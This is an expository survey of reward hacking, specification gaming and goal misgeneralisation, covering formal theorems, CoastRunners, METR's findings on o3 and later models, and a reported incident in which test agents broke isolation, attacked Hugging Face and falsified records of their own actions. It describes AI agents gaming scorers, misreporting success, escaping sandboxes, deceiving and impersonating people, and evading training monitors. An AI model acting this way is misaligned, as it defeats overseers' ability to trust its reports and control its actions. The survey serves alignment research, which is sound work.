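The best amount of optimisation pressure is somewhere between none, which forgoes this gain, and unlimited, which leads to catastrophe. The theorem does not determine that amount, and finding it would require some way to measure the intended return. The theorem also establishes only that a suitable proxy exists. Optimising an unsuitable one, such as the negative of the intended reward, would make things worse at any pressure.

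### Proxies that pass a test

Cross and colleagues ask whether a test of similarity to human values can exclude every catastrophic proxy. In their model, the human value function *f* and the agent's value function *g* both score states of the world. Researchers train the agent until *g* is provably close to *f* by some measure, then deploy it to optimise the world.

They define an optimiser by what it does to probabilities, without specifying how it works. It takes a target *g*, an initial distribution that covers every state and a level of optimising power *k*, and returns a new distribution over states with these properties:

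- At *k* = 0, the distribution does not change.
- As *k* increases, the expected value of the target never falls.
- As *k* goes to infinity, nearly all the probability moves to states where the target is close to its highest value.
- The expected value of the target approaches that highest value too.

The last two properties are equivalent when values are bounded, but not when values can grow without limit, because an optimiser could then raise the expected value by betting on ever smaller chances of ever better states.

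A proxy is η-catastrophic in their sense if unlimited optimisation pushes expected human value to η or below for every initial distribution and optimiser. Here η is a level of human value, whereas Marklund and colleagues use it for a fraction of what could be lost. A proxy is simply "catastrophic" if it drives human value to its minimum.

### A railway junction

The first of the three models has finitely many states, with values between 0 and 1. A proxy passes the test if it disagrees with *f* on no more than a share β of the states. If people consider no state perfect, so that *f* is always below 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever β allows a single error, because that error can give the worst state a value of 1.

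In the paper's example, an agent controls the switches at a junction that two trains are approaching. People prefer both trains to go straight. Turning one causes a delay, and turning both causes a crash.

| Final state | Human value | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

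One common optimiser, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each state's initial probability by exp(k · g) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If all four states start equally likely, it has the following effect.

| Optimising power *k* | Probability of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.006 |

A weak optimiser does little harm with this proxy, but a strong one almost always causes the crash. Twenty two-way switches would give 1,048,576 states, and a test would have to rule out an error in every one of them.

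If people consider some states perfect and *f* takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy needs more errors. Values cannot exceed 1, so the agent would value any correctly scored perfect state at least as highly as the crash. The proxy must therefore score every perfect state wrongly, as well as the worst state. With 1,000 perfect states, that means at least 1,001 errors.

### A thin spike

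The second model describes a state by *n* numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Both value functions, *f* and *g*, are continuous and range from 0 to 1. They pass the test if, for a state drawn from a probability density, the chance that they differ by more than α is below β.

Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass this test for every *f* and all positive α and β, however small. To build one, they lower the peaks of *f* slightly and add a spike that reaches 1 at the worst state. A thin enough spike almost never shows up in the test, but an unlimited optimiser ends up at that worst state. The workshop robot's reward model failed in much the same way when it scored the cellar too highly.

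The catastrophic result depends on the exceptions that β allows. If the proxy were within α of human value in every state, maximising it could lose at most 2α, because the proxy could be α too low for the best state and α too high for the chosen one.

The spike may also have to be extremely steep. Suppose the world is a line, the test samples it evenly with α = 0.01, and neither function can change by more than 10 per unit of distance. A proxy that reaches 1 at the worst state must then exceed human value by more than 0.01 over about 5 per cent of the line, so a test with β = 0.04 would catch it. A limit on steepness helps less when the world has more dimensions. In ten dimensions, a spike with the same slope can occupy less than a billionth of the space.

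*Formalizing the fragility of values*, an earlier research note from the same group, Dovetail, describes a case where misspecification is not catastrophic. If values are represented by a convex loss function over ordinary space, a small change in the function's parameters moves the optimum only slightly.

### Every attribute, in the wrong proportions

The third model builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work on proxies that omit attributes, but here the proxy includes every attribute. Human value and the proxy both rise with each attribute, and they differ only in how much of one attribute offsets a loss of another.

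An optimiser of such a proxy ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the feasible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when human value is η or less somewhere on the frontier. Their example is a restaurant agent rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the balance between the two is wrong, the agent may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

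Neth's example of happiness and beauty shows how much a complete list of attributes protects against a bad outcome. People value *x* + *y*, subject to the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Human value on the frontier is lowest at either end, where it is about 4.25, compared with 6.64 at the best point. Optimising a proxy that gives happiness 19 times the weight of beauty leads to no beauty at all. But no proxy that increases with both attributes can lead to the worst feasible state, which has neither, because that state is not on the frontier.

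The worst feasible state is reachable only if the feasible region has an unusual shape. The region must contain a state that, compared with any other feasible state, is higher in at least one attribute and lower in at least one other. Cross and colleagues describe such regions as possible but not very natural.

### From possible proxies to trained systems

The three models show that passing a similarity test does not guarantee safety under unlimited optimisation, but they do not show how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues say that the spiked function in their proof is not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

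Estimating that chance would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest one that favours simple functions, since there is evidence that neural networks do. But the probability of any given function would then depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, a problem that orthogonal value also has. Dovetail's research note states an unproven belief that a non-trivial share of the approximate values that might end up in an AI system would be catastrophic if strongly optimised, and that a non-trivial share would turn out well.

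The information bound is stronger because it covers every proxy with too few bits, not just a specially constructed one, but it assumes that outcomes, or cells of outcomes, have unrelated rewards. The bound in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also depends on attainable outcomes being rare, whereas in the models of Cross and colleagues a sufficiently powerful optimiser can reach any state.

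Both sets of theorems describe an agent that goes on maximising a fixed objective as its power grows. A forum post, *when is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, compares this to aligning a system once, with a technique such as RLHF, and then deploying it without further correction. Developers can instead keep updating the objective as they watch the system act, or let the system ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Neither set of theorems covers these approaches. Cross and colleagues also recommend designs that do not maximise, such as quantilisers.

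According to its abstract, the March paper's results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. But a deployed system need not be maximising an objective. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the network's parameters, after which nothing explicitly optimises the reward. The paper does not settle when these systems are safe, because they might still behave as if pursuing a fixed goal.

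## Specification gaming in trained systems

The theorems about catastrophe cover proxies that could exist, so we cannot use them to tell how often training exploits real ones, but recorded cases can help. To test a case against the definitions, we need to know the environment, the policy, the proxy and the intended reward. We also need some evidence that the designers intended that reward before the system failed, which is often the weakest part of the record.

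### The boat race and the catalogue

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes the best-known case, from the racing game CoastRunners. The proxy was the game's score, which a boat can raise by hitting targets along the course. The trained policy steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but OpenAI reports that its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

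The boat was meant to finish the race as quickly as possible, according to Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) in *Specification gaming*. They attribute its circling to reward shaping, because the rewards for hitting targets were meant to guide it round the course. A potential-based bonus would have given the boat no reason to circle. The evidence for the intended goal is strong here, even though the reward left it out, because few people would doubt that the point of a race is to finish it.

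By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The catalogue shows how varied these failures are but not how common, since it leaves out the training runs that went well.

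Krakovna and colleagues also admit they have no objective way to separate gaming from ingenuity. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised expert Go players with a move that helped it beat Lee Sedol, and people admired the move because the program's designers wanted it to win. The formal definitions use the intended reward to separate gaming from ingenuity, so their objectivity depends on the evidence for what that reward is.

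### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They also specified the intended rewards explicitly, then trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and checked whether the intended return fell.

| Flaw in the proxy | Example | Proxies tested | Intended return fell | Fell suddenly |
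|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights on the right goals | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different measure of what people want | Average speed in place of commute time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| The right measure over too small an area | Speed measured only near the on-ramp | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This pattern fits Neth's point that giving attributes the wrong weights can do much less damage than leaving one out, though nine hand-made cases are weak evidence about proxies in general.

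The sudden falls matter more for safety. In the traffic simulation, small neural networks let the self-driving cars merge, and only larger ones learned to block the on-ramp. Tests on small networks would have given little warning of this.

Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in ways other than increasing their size. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the proxy return about the same but lowered the intended return. In Riverraid, one proxy penalised jerky flying too little. Pan and colleagues list it among the four harmless proxies, but with longer training the intended return rose and then fell. A finding that a proxy is harmless therefore holds only for the amount of optimisation tested.

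Whether the pandemic policy could be seen as a failure or an ingenious solution depends heavily on what the researchers put into the intended reward. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, and kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the intended reward accounts for the political damage from restricting people before they see signs of an outbreak.

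### Rewards for language models

Language models have a much wider range of behaviour, and their designers seldom write down an intended reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey the research on them. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, they define the proxy gap as the intended reward minus the proxy reward:

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

In their account, reward hacking occurs when training makes a policy more likely to give answers that score well on the proxy but worse on the intended reward. They sort cases by what the policy exploits.

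| What the policy exploits | Example |
|---|---|
| Surface features that tend to score well | Long or flattering answers |
| An evaluator that checks only the result | A right answer with invented reasoning |
| The biases of the evaluator | Answers tailored to an AI judge's weaknesses |
| The task's surroundings | Rewritten tests or altered logs |

They attribute reward hacking to training that compresses many human aims into one score, optimises hard against it, and lets policies and evaluators adapt to each other until they share blind spots. They call reward hacking inevitable, which is a stronger claim than the theory supports. Compression alone creates ties, where a sound proof and a fabricated one get the same score, and a tie does not reverse any preference. The hackability theorem shows that almost every proxy reverses the ranking of some pair of policies, but not that training will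 find such a pair.

Several versions of ChatGPT learned to mention goblins and similar creatures, a mostly harmless example of a model learning a surface feature that was rewarded. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, reports that OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and that this model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained later models on some of the resulting text, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI had no reason to specify in advance how often a nerdy personality should mention goblins.

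### Coding agents and their tests

Coding agents fit the formal definition more closely, because the proxy is a set of automated tests or a scoring program and the intended reward is for code that works. METR, an independent evaluator, gave such tasks to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and described the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025).

In one task, METR asked o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The scorer compared the routine's output with a known answer and measured how long it took. o3's program searched the scorer's memory for the answer, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to run almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Together with the task instructions, these answers are good evidence that o3 had not misunderstood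 the task.

METR found specification gaming in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. On one of those tasks, o3 did it in every run. METR suggests that gaming is more common on RE-Bench because the model can read the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also be harder. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

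On another RE-Bench task, METR tried adding instructions to the prompt. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to game the task.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to game the task |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the result | 70% |

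A single run changes the result by five percentage points, so the table is too coarse for ranking the instructions. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute the behaviour to an unclear prompt.

More recent models have also gamed tests often. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Rogero, the report found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its runs on an early version of one benchmark. Rogero also cites a study in which the software company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on programming problems. The auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful solutions, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known fix instead of deriving one.

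These figures measure different things, since METR counted attempts and Cursor counted successes. Whether the behaviour Cursor counted is what people intend also depends on why they are using the agent. A user who needs a bug fixed may be delighted if the agent finds an existing fix, but someone who wants to measure the agent's skill learns little from it. The same policy can therefore have a high intended return at work and a low one in an evaluation.

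ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, avoids much of this uncertainty. Its programming tasks come with tests that deliberately contradict the written instructions. A program can pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate measures gaming directly.

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models game more. Rogero reports that they do on ImpossibleBench, except for Claude models, and in Cursor's data, except for GPT models. On SpecBench, more capable models gamed less. On another benchmark, some models that behaved well on standard tasks started gaming on harder versions, so comparisons between models depend on how hard the tasks are for each. Pan and colleagues' simulations had suggested a simpler trend.

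There is less evidence from everyday use. Rogero cites a study by the research group Transluce, which searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened checks on their work. Transluce judged nearly 2 per cent of the sessions to be severe cases. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model labelled 6 per cent of them as reward hacking and 43 per cent as overeagerness. Nobody has verified these complaints, and people post about failures more than successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often these problems occur per task.

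### Agents that went after the scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account based on six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

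The proxy was an automated scorer, and the intended reward was for solving the exercises within the test environment. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They also worked out how to falsify records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had solved each exercise. The environment was already isolated when the agents broke out of it, which is strong evidence that OpenAI intended them to solve the exercises inside it.

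This was an attempt at reward tampering. But the usual model has one agent that maximises its own return, and some of these agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Their behaviour makes more sense if we treat the whole group as following one policy and add up the agents' scores. None of the formal definitions specifies when to do this.

### Attempts to reduce gaming

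Closing loopholes helps, but capable agents look for others. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands for reaching the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

A second model can also monitor training and penalise any gaming it detects. METR warns that this rewards gaming that the monitor misses, and cites early evidence of this. Monitors rely heavily on what agents write about their plans. Belenky and colleagues cite results from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agent runs in which researchers had prompted models to cheat. With the false alarm rate held at 5 per cent, AI judges caught 62 per cent of the cheating when they could read the agents' reasoning and 44 per cent when they could see only the actions.

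In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) train a network so that when the monitor detects gaming, the resulting changes are confined to a designated set of parameters. They delete those parameters after training, which can also remove gaming that the monitor missed. They have tested this only with small models and simple monitors. They note that developers' own reports on recent frontier models still describe reward hacking.

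Gaming matters more if it leads to other misconduct. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training programme where those methods worked. Rogero reports that as the model learned to cheat, it also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behaviour from ordinary chats but not from more complex tasks. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, the study is better evidence of what gaming can lead to than of how often it does so.

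The same study had more success with "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that gaming the task is acceptable. This changes the stated intention but not the proxy, so the model no longer learns to disobey when it exploits a test. The study recommends the method only alongside other safeguards. Researchers do not fully understand why it works, and later work has found gaps.

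### How well anyone knows the intention

Belenky and colleagues compare the prompt a user gives a deployed agent to the proxy reward, and the user's full intention to the intended reward. The prompt leaves out requirements the user took for granted and options the user had already rejected. For example, an agent told to maximise test coverage can write tests that run every line and check nothing. Those tests satisfy the prompt, and the user may not realise the prompt was incomplete until they read them.

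This ambiguity explains more in some cases than in others. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which the prompt tells OpenAI's model Astra that it is being tested on "your ability to play chess", and a strong chess program is available on the same computer. Astra used the program in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the program in its final report. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When Hoang added to the prompt that "your own ability" meant the model's own thinking, Astra played five games without the program and lost.

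The definition may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but it may also have signalled that someone would check. Astra's silence about the program counts somewhat against a misunderstanding, though five games are too few to be sure. The o3 results are harder to attribute to ambiguity, because o3 admitted that its plan went against the user's intention and often made such plans even when told not to cheat.

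Evaluators are sometimes unsure whether a model has cheated. In one of METR's tasks, o3 often assumed that the answers to a set of programming problems were available and wrote code to read them, although they were not. METR counted this as reward hacking because training had probably taught the habit, but acknowledged that it was not clearly cheating.

METR also points out that o3 received no reward during these evaluations. Its behaviour is evidence of what training had rewarded. The base-policy definition concerns a policy optimised for the proxy in question, and o3 was not optimised for the evaluation score. Hackability still applies, because it compares how the score and the user's intention rank two policies, whether or not anyone trained on the score.

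Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts on that reasoning. The boat hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A coding model might instead seek reward without hacking it, leaving the tests alone only because it expects a grader to catch any tampering. Its intended return would be as high as an honest model's while the grader is there. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over people's instructions during training.

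### Which cases count as reward hacking

The definitions can lead to different judgements of the same model. Suppose a coding model solves 40 per cent of its tasks before reinforcement learning and never games the tests. Afterwards, it solves 60 per cent with working code and games the tests on another 10 per cent, so its pass rate is 70 per cent. Another model would solve 65 per cent with working code and never game the tests. To the user, working code is worth 1, an openly failed task is worth 0, and a gamed task is worth −*c*.

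| Standard | If c = 0 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended return after training | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Does the pass rate reverse a pair of policies? | Yes, it ranks the trained model above the third model | Yes, for the same reason |
| Is the trained model worse than the base policy, at 0.40? | No | Yes |
| Is it worse than deploying nothing, at 0? | No | No |

With *c* = 3, the trained model has hacked its reward by the base-policy threshold, but users are still better off with it than with no model. It is harmful by the standard for catastrophic performance only if *c* exceeds 6. Both classifications therefore depend on how much damage people suffer when they rely on code that only appears to work, which the published rates of gaming do not include.

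The recorded cases divide in a similar way.

| Case | Does the proxy reverse a pair of policies? | Worse than a base policy? | Worse than no agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Yes, circling outscores finishing | Yes if human players are the base policy, no if it is a boat that never finishes | No |
| Blocked on-ramp | Yes | Yes, compared with human drivers | Yes, within the simulation |
| o3's fast routine | Yes, it outscores a slower routine that works | Unknown without results from the model before reinforcement learning | Probably only slightly |
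| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes, if falsified success outscores honest failure | Yes, if the base policy stays within the test | Yes |

Every case passes the first test, as we would expect from the hackability theorem, so that test does little to separate serious cases from trivial ones. The base-policy test can also miss gaming when results are averaged across tasks. If o3 games under 1 per cent of its HCAST runs and solves many more tasks than its base model did, it counts as an improvement overall, even though it may count as reward hacking on the one task it gamed every time.

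A result can be worse than having no agent, and therefore harmful, without being catastrophic. The definition of catastrophic performance measures severity by comparing the loss with the orthogonal value, but nobody has calculated that for a real incident. The attack on Hugging Face left nearly all of what people value intact, so it would be catastrophic only to a very small degree. Agents with more power over the world outside their tests could cause a much larger loss.

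### A warning about training on scores

In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, summarises the reasoning he shared with Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures: training rewards systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that submitted malicious code to a software project during a safety test, then invented other users to pressure the maintainer.

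In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help only for the next few generations of models. These probabilities are one expert's judgement. Agents did deceive people and break into outside systems to complete a task or raise a score, which supports part of the argument, but these incidents do not show that such agents would go on to seek lasting control.

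METR was less worried in June 2025, when it called the cheating it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)", mainly because o3 was open about its methods and its faulty code was easy to spot. The 2026 attack weakens that reassurance, because the agents involved were working out how to falsify their own records. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, written two months before the lectures, Moody (2026) takes those incidents seriously but argues that the word "rogue" is misleadingly human and obscures other important issues. He was still worried that OpenAI's agents had impersonated humans in another incident, in which they used an old German-language wiki as a message board.

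## A correct reward and an unintended policy

Nearly all recorded cases of gaming were caused by a flawed score. But a policy can also fail after training on a reward that was correct in every training situation. Many policies behave identically in those situations and differently elsewhere, and training may produce any of them. Comparing the proxy with the intended reward cannot reveal this failure, because the two are the same.

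### Outer and inner alignment

The usual vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The base objective is whatever training optimises, which in reinforcement learning is the return under the proxy reward. The trained network may itself be an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. Training produces the mesa-objective, without anyone specifying it, because it led to good performance.

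Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward in training. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, only the agent that seeks doors still heads for the door as intended.

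Behaviour alone does not show whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behaviour. Hubinger later built a fuller set of definitions on this idea in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020).

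| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Every model that is optimal for the base objective, given perfect training and unlimited data, has a behavioural objective that is safe to pursue perfectly |
| Objective robustness | Pursuing the behavioural objective perfectly would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective |
| Inner alignment | The same condition for the mesa-objective, so it applies only to mesa-optimisers |
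| Capability robustness | The agent still pursues its behavioural objective well in new situations |

Outer alignment and objective robustness together give the agent an acceptable behavioural objective. If the agent also has capability robustness, it takes no actions that people would judge bad.

A reviewer of Hubinger's post objected that nobody has defined perfect inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports the objection, since even a complete record of behaviour is compatible with any reward, given some planner that maps that reward to the behaviour. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes equates outer misalignment with specification gaming and inner misalignment with goal misgeneralisation, but warns that other writers define some of these terms differently.

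### The coin at the end of the level

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

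The agent still picked up many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, reports that the agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

To distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's behaviour: a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and a mixture of arbitrary policies. They classify the behaviour as goal misgeneralisation if it earns low intended reward and is more probable under the first mixture. This test depends on prior probabilities and a model of how agents pursue rewards, and it may not identify a single goal. For example, the CoinRun agent could have been running to the right or towards a tall wall, and the researchers needed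 further experiments to favour the first interpretation.

In another test, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to pursue colour or shape, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

A third agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Marklund and colleagues describe rewards given for a means as if it were an end. Collecting keys earned this agent no reward, but it still treated them as an end.

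More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. Language models can learn a similar shortcut. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to choose by position.

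Greater skill can make this kind of failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the environment and a learned reward model. If the reward model is biased, a better model of the environment helps the agent plan more competently for the wrong goal.

### Equal in training, unequal in deployment

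Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state the problem formally. Let θ be a level, such as one maze layout, and let Λ(θ) be its probability. A policy's return over all levels is

J(π; Λ) = Σ Λ(θ) · J(π; θ).

Training and deployment use different distributions over levels, but the reward is correct in both. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching some cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of the maze. One policy goes to the cheese and another to the corner. The table ignores discounting and assumes that the mouse heading for the corner never comes across the cheese on its way.

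| Levels with the cheese elsewhere | Return of the cheese policy | Return of the corner policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (training) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 per cent (training) | 1 | 0.99 |
| All (deployment) | 1 | 0 |

If the cheese never moves in training, both policies take the same steps there and have the same occupancy measure. They therefore earn the same return under every reward function, so separating them would require different training levels rather than a corrected reward.

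The policies are also hard to separate if the cheese rarely moves, because training seldom finds an exact optimum. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the unintended goal (the corner) loses more than C of the intended return there. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is at most ε, some policy comes within ε of the best training return, pursues the unintended goal perfectly in deployment, and loses more than βC of the intended return there. This policy can pursue the unintended goal throughout training because doing so loses no return in ordinary levels and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so the average loss is at most α. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

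Their remedy is to minimise the largest regret in any level instead of maximising the average return. The corner policy's largest regret is 1. A policy that can see the level can in principle be optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret is also at most ε under any deployment distribution over the same levels.

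In practice, a second algorithm looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on them. The researchers tested two such algorithms in three maze tasks and compared them with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels. In the cheese task, ordinary training produced the corner policy unless at least about 10 per cent of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. Every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1 per cent of levels did. The most flexible method, which also creates new levels by editing existing ones, succeeded at every positive share they tried, down to one level in 100,000, but only when it could calculate the best possible return exactly. When it had to estimate that return from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests task.

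The method also needs a reliable reward in the distinguishing levels, which are often the unusual cases that designers forget. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example where a reliable reward could be hard to provide. An agent learns to label code as correct or incorrect from training labels that are all accurate. It may learn to predict which code is correct, or what the human engineer would say. These predictions differ on code designed to fool the engineer, but to train the agent on that code, developers would need labels from someone the code does not fool.

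### Whether a trained policy pursues reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward is not the goal of a trained policy at all. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, the change to the network after each action is proportional to

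(return that followed) · ∇ log π(a | s),

where the gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward sets the size of the change. Nothing in this calculation requires the network to represent reward.

Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations behind those actions, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the robot later learns what the button does, Turner expects the robot to leave it alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press the button instead of binning rubbish.

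One objection is that training selects policies that earn more reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, as redness accompanied the doors. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the reward-maximising policy don't support this objection, because they assume that the agent tries every action, including those that would destroy it. Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and instead ask what behaviour each reward reinforces. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023) summarises a later essay in which Turner argues that dividing the problem into outer and inner alignment adds unnecessary difficulties. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the original argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include PPO.

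Several researchers replied under Turner's post. Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first strategy. The two strategies would do equally well only if the reward matched the task perfectly. Lukas Finnveden argued similarly that an agent trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out what the person will rate highly. Byrnes countered that early in training an agent might come to want the task completed, and then avoid experiences that would change this desire. He would still soften Turner's conclusion to say that agents will not *necessarily* maximise reward. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of the 2019 paper on learned optimisation, thought that paper already contained the basic point.

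During training, o3 increasingly sided with its grader, which supports Christiano's expectation, at least for language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures such a tendency by training models on synthetic documents that change their beliefs about what a grader rewards, so that the grader's preferences conflict with those of users or developers. After the researchers trained one open model to hack its rewards, its average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 per cent. OpenAI reports that several frontier models reasoned explicitly about the grader during training, without special prompting.

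These models had been trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning began, and Turner said he had not yet analysed that case. Siding with a grader also does not show that a model values reward for its own sake, because it might be seeking approval to avoid modification.

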